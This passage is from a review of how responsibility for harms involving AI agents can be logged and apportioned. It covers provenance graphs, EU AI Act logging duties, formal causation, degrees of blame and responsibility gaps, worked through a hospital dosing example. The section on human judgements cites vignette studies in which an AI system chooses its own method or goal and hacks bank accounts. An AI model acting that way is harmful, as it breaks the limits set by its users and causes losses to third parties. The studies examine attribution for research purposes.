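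*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the PROV model to AI agents. It adds nodes for each prompt, response, use of an AI model, and tool the agent runs. Its example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model predicts the results of different settings, and an AI agent chooses among them. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so one mistake can affect many later layers. A program can trace a bad choice back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, and forward to the layers it may have affected.

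Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a simulated printing process because the live connection to the sensors was unfinished. They did not measure how often a search found the true source of an error. An arrow labelled "used" also does not show that the input made any difference, since the agent may have had the correct weight and ignored it. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for audit trails, which show the order of events but not their causes.

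The most detailed working case comes from X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory, where one scientist directed a team of AI agents for more than 50 hours. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues kept every message and used AI models to identify who had proposed, decided and corrected what (*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, 2026). They counted a link between two steps only if at least two of three model verifiers agreed on it. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, and about half of all decisions used another participant's input. If decisions in hospitals are similar, a log with one name per decision will often omit someone who influenced it.

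*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that even an accurate graph can mislead if its software has an undeclared rule for when two records refer to the same thing. Suppose the hospital's policy treats an order as the same order after a spelling correction, but the software gives it a new number after every edit. A search for approvals of the final order will miss one that a clinician gave before the correction, even though every entry is true.

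### Measuring missing links

Delegation makes it harder to trace an action to a party. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define two measures of how well a record lets an auditor do this. For each relevant action, they take the true chain from whoever carried it out back to whoever started the task, and count how much of it the auditor can recover before the first gap.

**Attribution completeness** is the fraction of relevant actions for which the auditor can recover the whole chain. **Attribution chain depth** is the average length of the recovered part.

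Suppose the hospital's AI agent passes the dose calculation to a separate calculator program, which looks up the drug's limit in a database. The log omits which program called the calculator:

| Action | True chain | Recovered part | Length recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the limit | Database, calculator, AI agent, hospital | Database, calculator | 2 of 4 |
| Propose the dose | AI agent, hospital | All | 2 of 2 |
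| Check the dose | Checking program, hospital | All | 2 of 2 |
| Approve the dose | Clinician A, hospital | All | 2 of 2 |

Attribution completeness = 3/4 = 0.75

Attribution chain depth = (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2

If the missing link were restored, completeness would be 1 and depth 2.5. Depth is hard to interpret alone, because an average of 2 is perfect if every true chain has two members. Both measures also require knowing the true chains, so testers can calculate them for a staged run, but an investigator who has only the hospital's log cannot.

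Nian and colleagues also prove that a program cannot decide whether someone followed a rule if the log omits information the rule depends on. Adding more entries of the same kind does not help. For example, Duty 3 requires Clinician A to compare the dose with its limit before approving it. If the approval record has no field for this comparison, the program can return only "undecidable".

They did not measure completeness or depth on any deployed system. Their evidence comes from three tools that they developed themselves:

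- A scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security warnings, 269 of them critical. These are indirect evidence about record-keeping, and some may be false alarms. When they scanned another project with a later version of the tool, an automatic filter classed 615 of 680 warnings as likely false positives.
- A program that checks each action before it runs blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. It also kept signed, hash-chained records. The typical delay was 8.3 milliseconds, but the program often recorded only the immediate actor and not the chain behind it.
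- A method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text can help when logs are missing. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text (measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words) to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it scored 22–24% at identifying agents, compared with 0–4% for other methods.

The results make it hard to argue that keeping good records would slow agents down too much. They also suggest that without such records, investigators can work out only a little about who did what.

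### Does responsibility require explicit provenance?

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can assign responsibility for agents' actions without such records. Their starting point is that harm can arise from a combination of components that each passed a safety review. No single company designed the combination, so each can blame another. They conclude that agent systems need records with three properties:

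- **Quantifiability:** the records yield a number for each party's causal contribution.
- **Traceability:** they tie responsibility to what happened and to what each party knew or should have known.
- **Interventionability:** the system produces them continuously, so that someone can stop it before the harm occurs.

The case for traceability is the most convincing. In the dosing example, without a record of who changed the checking program, the hospital and the program's developer could blame each other indefinitely. The hospital might still have to compensate the patient, since liability does not always require fault.

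Quantifiability is more difficult. Hu and colleagues define a party's contribution as

probability of harm given what happened − probability of harm without that party's decisions.

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to this contribution if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. In the dosing example, the agent's proposal and the checking program's failure each contribute 1 − 0 = 1. Clinician A contributes 1 − 1 = 0, because Clinician B's approval would have been enough without A's. The same is true of Clinician B, so both get a share of zero, although the overdose could not have happened unless at least one of them approved the dose. Hu and colleagues add a rule against escaping responsibility, but it covers only parties whose contribution is above zero.

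The second probability in the formula also concerns events that never happened, so no log contains it. Hu and colleagues accept that the number is a theoretical ideal, which investigators could approximate by replaying events with changes. A program can often establish a breach of duty without the number.

The shares of responsibility must add up to 1, and any remainder goes to institutions such as regulators. Hu and colleagues say institutions bear the remainder only if they had the power to prevent or absorb the problem and failed to. If no institution had that power, there is still a responsibility gap, even though the rule appears to eliminate such gaps.

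Being able to intervene during a run is useful for safety, but a record can support accountability even if nobody reads it until afterwards. Hu and colleagues tested whether a program could predict failure from the early steps of an agent's run. On four sets of tasks, trained monitors did much better than chance. On web tasks, one warning sign was a poorly matched search query, which typically appeared a quarter of the way through the run and carried an estimated 51% risk of failure. They suggest that this points to the developer of the search component, who had not specified its limits. But the experiment tested only whether failure could be predicted, so linking the bad query to a particular developer was their own interpretation.

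They also reply to two objections. The first is that record-keeping slows deployment, and they answer that lack of trust is the bigger obstacle. The second is that people will disagree about how to weigh different kinds of responsibility, and they answer that explicit weights at least make the disagreement visible.

### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems.

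The Act does not require hash chains or signatures. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only use for which Article 12 specifically requires logs to identify the people who verified the results. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 12 and still lack good evidence of who approved a dose.

These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the Act's Chapter III, which contains all three articles, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

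- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and biometrics
- **2 August 2028** for systems built into products that already fall under EU safety law, which include medical devices

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

Some papers describe the duties as already in force. Ojewale and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that Article 12 "requires" automatic logging, seven months before the duties were originally due to start. Sharif's first draft, in March, correctly gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the August revision kept that date more than three weeks after the Omnibus had changed it.

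### Privacy, cost and control of the log

Complete transcripts like those Luthra and colleagues used would be much more sensitive in a hospital, because they would contain patients' details and every clinician's hesitations and mistakes. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible and warn against using logs to justify surveilling workers.

Sharif's format stores fingerprints of inputs and outputs instead of the originals, so a program could not compare the dose with its limit unless the hospital had kept the order elsewhere. Someone who knew everything in an order except the dose could also discover it by computing the fingerprint for every plausible dose until one matched. If a patient has a right to have data erased, Sharif allows a "tombstone" entry to replace the content while keeping the chain intact.

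Storage is a smaller problem. A hospital that logged four entries for each of a million orders a year would need about 256 gigabytes a year, even if every entry reached Sharif's recommended maximum of 64 kilobytes. That fits on one ordinary disk. Storing full conversations, images or sensor data would take far more. Reading the log is harder, since nobody can review four million entries by hand. Ojewale and colleagues call for tools that summarise logs and flag unusual events.

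Whoever owns the log usually decides what goes into it, a problem that also arises with vehicle data recorders, trading records and clinical audit logs. A hospital benefits from recording each clinician's approval because it helps show that a human was in charge. It benefits less from recording that the clinician had 60 orders to check that hour or had complained about missing alerts. A log with only the approvals could pass every test for tampering and still lead people to blame the clinicians. An independent log operator could stop the hospital from rewriting the log, but a regulator or a contract would have to require entries on workload and complaints.

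## Causation and degrees of responsibility

A log can show that Clinician A approved the overdose without showing whether the approval made any difference. To decide that, courts usually start with the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in civil injury cases.

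In the dosing example, the agent's proposal and the checking program's silence pass the test, but the two approvals fail it because either would have been enough without the other. Hu and colleagues' formula gave both clinicians a share of zero for the same reason. Taken literally, the test implies that neither clinician caused the harm.

### Where the but-for test fails

The clinicians' case is an example of **overdetermination**, in which each of several events would have been enough by itself to cause the outcome. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a tree and an arsonist drops a match, and the forest would have burned down even if only one of these had happened.

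In **preemption**, one event brings about the outcome before another can. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it caused the outcome. In the hospital example, Clinician A's approval would preempt Clinician B's if the pump started as soon as A approved the dose and B approved it a minute later.

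The test finds too many causes when it is applied to **omissions**. The overdose would not have happened if the checking program had raised an alert, but it also would not have happened if a passing nurse had read the screen or a visitor had unplugged the pump. People single out the checking program because its job was to raise an alert. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing groups of AI agents and robots, likewise includes a missing action in its causal model only if a duty required it, so the duty register determines which omissions the system considers.

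### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that uses structural causal models. A model of the dosing example needs five variables, each 1 (true) or 0 (false):

- *P*: the agent proposes the overdose
- *S*: the checking program stays silent
- *A* and *B*: Clinicians A and B approve the dose
- *O*: the patient receives the overdose

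O = P and S and (A or B)

All five were 1 on the day. Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In the modified version, a set of one or more events is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. the events and the outcome all happened;
2. changing the events would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had;
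3. no smaller set of those events meets the first two conditions.

Changing *P* to 0 makes *O* 0, so the proposal is a cause. The checking program's silence is also a cause. Changing *A* alone leaves *O* at 1, whichever other variables the program holds fixed. Changing *A* and *B* together makes *O* 0, so the two approvals together are a cause, and Halpern calls each one "part of a cause". Under the earlier versions of the definition, other variables can also take values they did not actually have. Each approval is then a cause by itself, because it would have been decisive if the other clinician had refused.

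The second condition handles preemption if the model includes whether each rock hit the bottle. If the program holds fixed that Billy's rock missed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still shatters when the program removes it. The third condition excludes irrelevant events. Without it, the combination of dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of a fire whenever dropping the match did.

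Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, so he tests his on examples. In one example, a company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, a second company dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the two together are the cause. If it takes 80, only the first company is a cause, because its pollution was enough without the second company's. Halpern notes that the law would typically want to call the second company a contributing cause too.

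### The NESS test

Lawyers have their own remedy for overdetermination, the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. An event is a cause under this test if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome. The proposal, the silence and Clinician A's approval were together enough to produce the overdose, but the proposal and the silence alone were not. Clinician A's approval is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Clinician B's.

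*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". It proposes that a set of events is sufficient if setting the corresponding variables in a causal model guarantees the outcome. Under this definition, the NESS test also depends on a model.

Preemption is also a problem for a simple version of the test, because Billy's accurate throw looks sufficient to break the bottle. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) points out that Wright's full version applies to each link in a chain of events. Billy's throw would have to cause a hit, and the hit would have to cause the shattering. His rock never hit the bottle, so his throw does not count as a cause.

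The legal and computational approaches often give the same result. Du and Chen prove that their causal test, which uses Halpern's modified definition, matches the NESS test whenever adding a harmful act cannot prevent the harm. The dosing example meets this condition.

### Degree of responsibility

These tests sort events into causes and non-causes, but some causes seem to matter more than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare an election won by 11 votes to 0 with one won by 6 to 5. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory in both elections, but each seems less important in the first. They define an event's degree of responsibility as

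1/(k + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event alone. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each vote has degree 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1.

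In the dosing example:

| Event | What must change first | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes the overdose | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| The checking program stays silent | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Clinician A approves | Clinician B refuses | 1 | 1/2 |
| Clinician B approves | Clinician A refuses | 1 | 1/2 |

Du and Chen calculate the degree from the modified definition instead. They divide 1 by the total number of events in the cause and variables held fixed. The cause containing Clinician A's approval has two events and requires no variables to be held fixed, so the degree is again 1/2. But the two methods can give different degrees. Suzy's throw has degree 1 under Chockler and Halpern's formula, because holding Billy's miss fixed changes nothing. It has degree 1/2 under Du and Chen's, because they count the variable that was held fixed.

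Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for degree of responsibility. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, although the second could fairly say that 99 other people voted the same way. The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. Suppose a porch can bear 999 pounds, and it collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of 1/2 and propose weights to reflect the amounts. But by their own definition each has degree 1, with or without weights, because the porch would have held if either had stayed away.

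### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was.

They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, one of whom has live bullets, though none knows which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thought he had a 1 in 10 chance of having the live bullets, each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

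Suppose Clinician A believed there was a 1% chance that a dose with no alert was an overdose, and a 50% chance that Clinician B would approve it. If Clinician B approves an overdose, Clinician A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and otherwise it is 1. The degree of blame is

0.01 × (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.0075.

But duty 3 required Clinician A to compare the dose with its limit. Anyone who had done so would have been certain that it was an overdose, and the degree of blame would be

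1 × (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.75.

The formula for degree of blame does not determine which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's actual beliefs give a degree of blame of 0, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked. A program can calculate the degree of blame once a court has decided what a careful clinician would have known.

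### Dividing responsibility into shares

The four degrees in the dosing example add up to 3, so a court that treated them as shares of a €100,000 award would collect €300,000. Each degree measures how close one event was to being decisive, and an outcome can depend entirely on several events at once. Du and Chen likewise warn that their degrees are not shares. Dividing each degree by 3 would make the total 1, but nothing in the definition justifies dividing compensation that way.

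The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, does produce shares. If the four contributions to the overdose are added one at a time, one of them completes the set needed for the overdose. A participant's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which their contribution completes the set.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders:

- **Clinician A** completes the set only by arriving third, after both programs and before Clinician B. The programs can arrive in either order, so this happens in 2 orders, and the share is 2/24 = 1/12.
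- **Clinician B** also has a share of 1/12, by the same reasoning.
- **The AI agent** completes the set by arriving last (6 orders), or by arriving third after the checking program and one clinician (4 orders). Its share is 10/24 = 5/12.
- **The checking program** has the same share, 5/12.

The shares add up to 1, but five-sixths falls on two programs, which cannot pay. A court would still have to decide which parties are responsible for those programs.

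*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that degrees of responsibility allow comparisons between different events, while Shapley values compare the participants in one event. If a third clinician had also approved the dose, each clinician's degree would fall to 1/3, while the two programs' degrees would stay at 1. The clinicians' combined Shapley share would fall from 1/6 to 1/10, so adding approvers makes the human part of the total look smaller.

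Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use Shapley values to divide the blame of a group. They imagine 100 fishermen who all overfish a lake, killing all the fish. Ten would have been enough, and each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish. None believes that holding back would help, so a measure based on each person's own influence gives everyone almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern instead ask how much the group could have reduced the risk by coordinating, and how costly that would have been:

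group blame = reduction in probability × (N − extra cost)/N,

where *N* sets how much weight cost receives.

The two clinicians are in a similar position if each expects the other to approve. Suppose a short conversation about who would check the dose would have reduced the probability of the overdose from 0.9 to 0.1, at an extra cost of 5, with *N* set at 100. The group's blame is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the clinicians are interchangeable, each receives 0.38. If they had no way to talk, the cost would be much higher and the blame close to 0. Friedenberg and Halpern show that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the blame that satisfies several properties they consider desirable. Someone still has to supply the probabilities and costs.

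Courts may not want to divide responsibility into shares. Chockler and Halpern note that under joint and several liability, a common rule in American law, if Suzy and Billy together broke a $100 bottle and Billy had no money, the owner could recover the full $100 from Suzy.

### The difficulty of exact calculation

A program can find the causes in the dosing example by trying all 16 combinations of the four actions. With 40 yes-or-no variables, there would be about a trillion combinations. Halpern proved that deciding whether one event is an actual cause is NP-complete under the modified definition. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. Computing degrees of responsibility is at least as hard in general.

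Du and Chen therefore restrict their exhaustive search to the messages connected with one incident. Others are extending the methods to systems that involve chance. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds degrees of responsibility to a logic for such systems, and proves that a program can check the logic's formulas with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) proposes another graded score, which also depends on the model. For an incident with few participants, these computational limits matter much less than the choice of model.

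### When an AI system decides whether to ask

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to Shapley values because the participant who contributes most to a task may receive the most blame. They propose a method for systems in which an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and flags the others for a human. The human sees the original data and the model's output for each flagged case, and can overrule the model only in those cases.

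They measure the blameworthiness of the whole arrangement by how much it raises the probability of error compared with a human working alone, with a discount for any savings. For a single error, they ask whether the human alone would also have made it:

| Type of error | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable: the human alone would have made it too | Yes | The human |
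| Inevitable | No | The AI and the designer of the flagging rule |
| Avoidable: the human alone would have been right | Usually no | The AI and the designer of the flagging rule |

The second row does not follow from causation, since asking the human would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues justify it by arguing that an AI system should always consider whether asking for help might prevent an error, which in effect treats failing to ask as a breach of duty. Their scheme has trouble with a flagged case in which the model's wrong suggestion misleads a human who would otherwise have been right. The scheme counts this error as avoidable, so the human bears no responsibility and the designer is responsible, even though the flagging rule worked.

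Their main experiment used 5,863 chest X-rays, some showing pneumonia. A weak neural network decided the cases it was confident about and passed uncertain ones to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.896 for the stronger network alone and 0.831 for the combination. Of the 158 errors, 73 were avoidable, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 2 were inevitable and flagged. The method assigned responsibility to the simulated doctor only for those last 2. For the 83 unflagged inevitable errors, more than half the total, it assigned responsibility to the AI and the designer because the AI had not consulted the simulated doctor, even though doing so would not have helped. Since no real doctor took part, the experiment could not show how people respond to an AI system's suggestions.

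In a second experiment, GPT-4 replaced one of two human essay graders. Agreement with the reference scores was 0.478, where 1 is perfect, and Qi and colleagues reported a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This calculation does not follow their definition, which requires a comparison with human graders working without the AI.

### How people judge human-AI teams

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tested whether people's judgements of responsibility follow what would have happened otherwise. They showed 50 participants 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI system shared a car and failed to reach work on time. The human knew about closed roads and the AI knew about traffic. Partway through each trip, the AI asked the human who should drive the rest of the way. Participants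 rated the responsibility of both the human and the AI from 0 to 100.

The commutes came in pairs that looked the same, except that in one of each pair the opposite choice of driver would have got them to work on time. Participants rated the human about 6.5 points more responsible in those commutes, but the 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 13.8, so the effect may be zero. The average ratings of the human had a correlation of 0.83 with a formula that combined the counterfactual result with how expected the opposite choice was, compared with 0.38 for a formula that used only how long the human had driven.

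The pattern reversed for the AI. Driving time predicted ratings of its responsibility almost perfectly (0.96), while the counterfactual formula did worse (0.64). These ratings varied little between commutes, so the result may not hold more widely. Participants also differed a great deal. Driving time best predicted how 21 of the 50 participants rated the human, and the full formula was best for only 3.

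Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In five online studies, British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after dealing with a user. They rated how far each had caused the losses, again from 0 to 100. About 160 people took part in the second study, each reading one of three versions:

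| What the AI decided | User's average rating | AI's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user told it to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 |
| The method: the user only told it to make money | 51 | 80 |
| The goal and the method | 48 | 78 |

In the first version, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user or without the AI, yet they rated the user 20 points higher. Something other than counterfactual dependence must explain the gap, and Carro and Lagnado suggest the AI's perceived lack of autonomy.

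The third study swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to make money by hacking and the human did it, the human's rating was 84 and the AI's was 56. When the AI told the human only to make money and the human chose to hack, the ratings were 93 and 27. Following orders reduced the human's rating by 9 points, much less than it reduced the AI's rating when the AI was the one following orders.

Participants could give both the user and the AI high ratings, and often did, but the ratings sometimes behaved like shares of a fixed total. In the fifth study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user only asked for money, the user's rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. The tool's rating was 78, almost the same as the undivided AI's. Adding a negligent developer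 in the fourth study also lowered the user's rating but left the AI's largely unchanged.

Splitting one necessary contribution into two would leave the user's degree of responsibility at 1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition, but would reduce the user's share from 1/2 to 1/3 under the Shapley method. People seem to mix the two ideas, which is a reason to explain to a court which one a number represents. The formula shouldn't be chosen for how well it matches people's ratings, because a company could then reduce a user's apparent responsibility just by describing its product as several parts.

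### Who chose the variables?

As Kacianka and colleagues cautioned, conclusions from a causal model hold only relative to that model, so whoever builds it can influence all these calculations. Halpern accepts that there may be no single right model and considers this a strength, because the argument is then about which model better describes the world. His forest-fire example shows how much can depend on that choice, and the same change works on the dosing example. Add a variable *N* that is true only if Clinician B approves and Clinician A does not:

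N = B and not A

O = P and S and (A or N)

For every combination of the four actions, the outcome is the same as before. But *N* was 0 on the day. If a program holds *N* at 0 and removes Clinician A's approval, there is no overdose, so Clinician A's degree of responsibility rises from 1/2 to 1. Clinician B's falls from 1/2 to 0.

This result relies on an odd scenario in which Clinician B approves the dose, Clinician A does not, and the pump still does nothing. Chockler and Halpern allow modellers to rule out such scenarios. Doing so here would return Clinician A's degree to 1/2 but leave Clinician B's at 0. Requiring evidence for every added variable would be a better safeguard. If the pump's record showed that Clinician A's approval had started it before Clinician B's arrived, that would be a good reason to treat the two clinicians differently.

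The two programs keep a degree of 1 in both models because the models agree about what would have happened if either program had acted differently. The objection is therefore most serious for participants whose contributions were redundant. An investigator could calculate the degrees under every model the parties seriously propose and report the range.

Shapley values are less stable than degrees of responsibility. If one company supplied both programs and the model treated them as a single participant, the company's share would fall from 5/6 to 2/3, and each clinician's would double to 1/6. The degrees of responsibility would not change.

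A model can also leave a party out. The model above has no variable for the hospital's failure to test the checking program after an update, so the hospital cannot be a cause. If the test would have revealed the fault and led to a repair, adding the variable would give the hospital's omission a degree of 1. Under Du and Chen's rule, duty 5 in the register would require this variable, whoever built the model. But if nobody had written duty 5 down, the rule would not require it, and the hospital's degree could remain 0.

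## Who could have prevented the outcome

Causal models can show whether an outcome would have changed if someone had acted differently. In a second formal tradition, someone is responsible for a harm if they had a strategy (a plan for what to do in each situation) that would have prevented it, whatever everyone else did.

This is a strict version of the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds people responsible only for what they could have avoided. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave counterexamples to the principle in 1969. AI researchers often adopt it anyway, partly because a program can test whether a strategy for preventing the outcome exists.

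### Games drawn as trees

An extensive-form game is a tree of everything that could happen. Each branching point belongs to one participant, each branch is an action, and each endpoint is an outcome. In the dosing example, the AI agent moves first, followed by the checking program, Clinician A and Clinician B. Each has two options, so the tree has 16 endpoints, and the patient receives the overdose at three of them. If a participant cannot tell two branching points apart, their strategy must assign the same action to both.

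Baier, Funke and Majumdar use such trees in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* to define three kinds of responsibility. Each applies to the smallest groups that pass a test:

- **Forward responsibility** concerns the whole tree before anyone acts. The group has a joint strategy that rules out the harm.
- **Strategic backward responsibility** concerns what happened on one occasion. At some point, the group could have guaranteed that the harm would not occur, given what its members knew.
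- **Causal backward responsibility** also concerns one occasion, but takes the other participants' strategies as given. The group could have prevented the harm by acting differently, even if its members had no way of knowing this.

In one example, four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can save one person. The first and third help, but the second and fourth do not. Only the fourth is strategically responsible for the death, because she knew her help would be decisive, while the second could still hope that the others would help.

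In the dosing example, the AI agent and the checking program are each forward responsible on their own. The two clinicians are forward responsible only together, because either one's approval is enough.

Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among individuals, giving a group a value of 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise. The forward shares are 5/12 for each program and 1/12 for each clinician, as in the earlier calculation. The causal shares are the same if both clinicians would have approved the dose regardless. But if Clinician B copies Clinician A, which would leave the same two approvals in the log, then A could have stopped the overdose alone. A's causal share rises to 1/3, each program's falls to 1/3, and B's falls to 0.

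This approach conflicts with Halpern and Pearl's definition, under which Suzy is a cause of the broken bottle but Billy is not, because his rock missed. Baier and colleagues object that the miss was nobody's decision, and hold both children responsible. They compare the children to two assassins who shoot the same person without knowing about each other. Their rule would also prevent shifting responsibility between the clinicians by adding a variable to the model, since the added variable was not anyone's action.

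Being able to prevent an outcome is different from being at fault for it, however. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. In the paper's model, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so only the uncle could have prevented the collision. Under its definition, he is therefore responsible, although he was trying to obey the law.

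### The gap between the clinicians

Both programs could have prevented the overdose, but neither is a party. Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what software does should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers for now. The hospital and the developers might then be responsible, but the hospital required an approval so that a person would also be in control. Neither clinician was individually responsible under the strict definition.

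In this literature, a responsibility gap is a harm that no individual could have prevented alone. If we consider only the clinicians, the hospital's approval rule creates one. Suppose the overdose has reached them without an alert, Clinician A decides first, and Clinician B sees A's decision:

| Clinician A | Clinician B | Overdose? | Who could have guaranteed prevention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Yes | Neither |
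| Approves | Refuses | Yes | Neither |
| Refuses | Approves | Yes | Clinician B |
| Refuses | Refuses | No | – |

The strangest result is in the second row, where clinician A gave the only approval but is not responsible, because B might have approved if A had refused. The but-for test would count A as a cause if B would have refused anyway.

Requiring both approvals closes the gap. Either clinician can then block the overdose by refusing, so both are responsible if it happens. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and warn that each person may blame the other or leave the problem for the other to fix.

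The two-approval rule also creates a responsibility gap when the dose is not given. Suppose the dose is correct and urgent, but Clinician A refuses it. Clinician B cannot overrule A, and A could not have guaranteed the treatment because B might also have refused. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, find the same pattern in the launch procedure for American Minuteman II missiles. After the president authorises a launch, two officers must simultaneously turn keys 12 feet apart. All three people are responsible if the missiles launch, because any of them could have prevented it. If the missiles do not launch, nobody is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a launch alone.

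They proved that a procedure has no gap for either outcome if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which, however events unfold, one individual can at some point guarantee either outcome alone. The hospital could satisfy this condition by letting Clinician B overrule Clinician A in both directions, but A's decision would then be only advice. The theorem assumes that everyone knows what has happened so far and that there are exactly two possible outcomes. It fails if there is a third.

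In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) treat overlapping responsibility as a benefit because several participants can catch one another's mistakes. A procedure has *k*-oversight if at least *k* participants are responsible for every harmful outcome. They proved that if reassigning decisions can achieve *k*-oversight, it can do so with only *k* participants, and they give a fast algorithm to find such an assignment. But the responsible participants can all be AI agents. The original dosing procedure already has two-oversight because either program alone could have prevented any overdose, though no human alone could have.

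### Responsibility for the gap

When nobody is responsible for a harm, someone who could have prevented that gap in responsibility may have second-order responsibility. Clinician A has it in the first two rows of the table, because Clinician B would have been responsible for any overdose if A had refused the dose. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) illustrates the idea with a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible; otherwise the chair has second-order responsibility. If the chair was ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap, for which someone else might have third-order responsibility.

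They proved that in a procedure with *n* participants, someone is always responsible at order *n* or below. This requires that each participant acts once, in a fixed order, knowing all earlier choices, and that some combination of actions avoids the harm. The theorem does not apply if the clinicians decide without seeing each other's answers. Neither can then prevent the gap, so no higher order of responsibility will close it.

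Even when the theorem applies, it may identify someone who does not deserve much blame. Clinician A's job was to check a dose, and nobody asked A to ensure that B would be accountable, whereas the conference chair's job was to make sure that somebody reviewed the paper.

The hospital is a more natural choice. Suppose the game begins with the hospital deciding whether to require one approval or two. It cannot guarantee that no overdose will happen, but by requiring two approvals it can guarantee that a clinician will be responsible for any overdose. If it requires only one, the hospital shares second-order responsibility with Clinician A.

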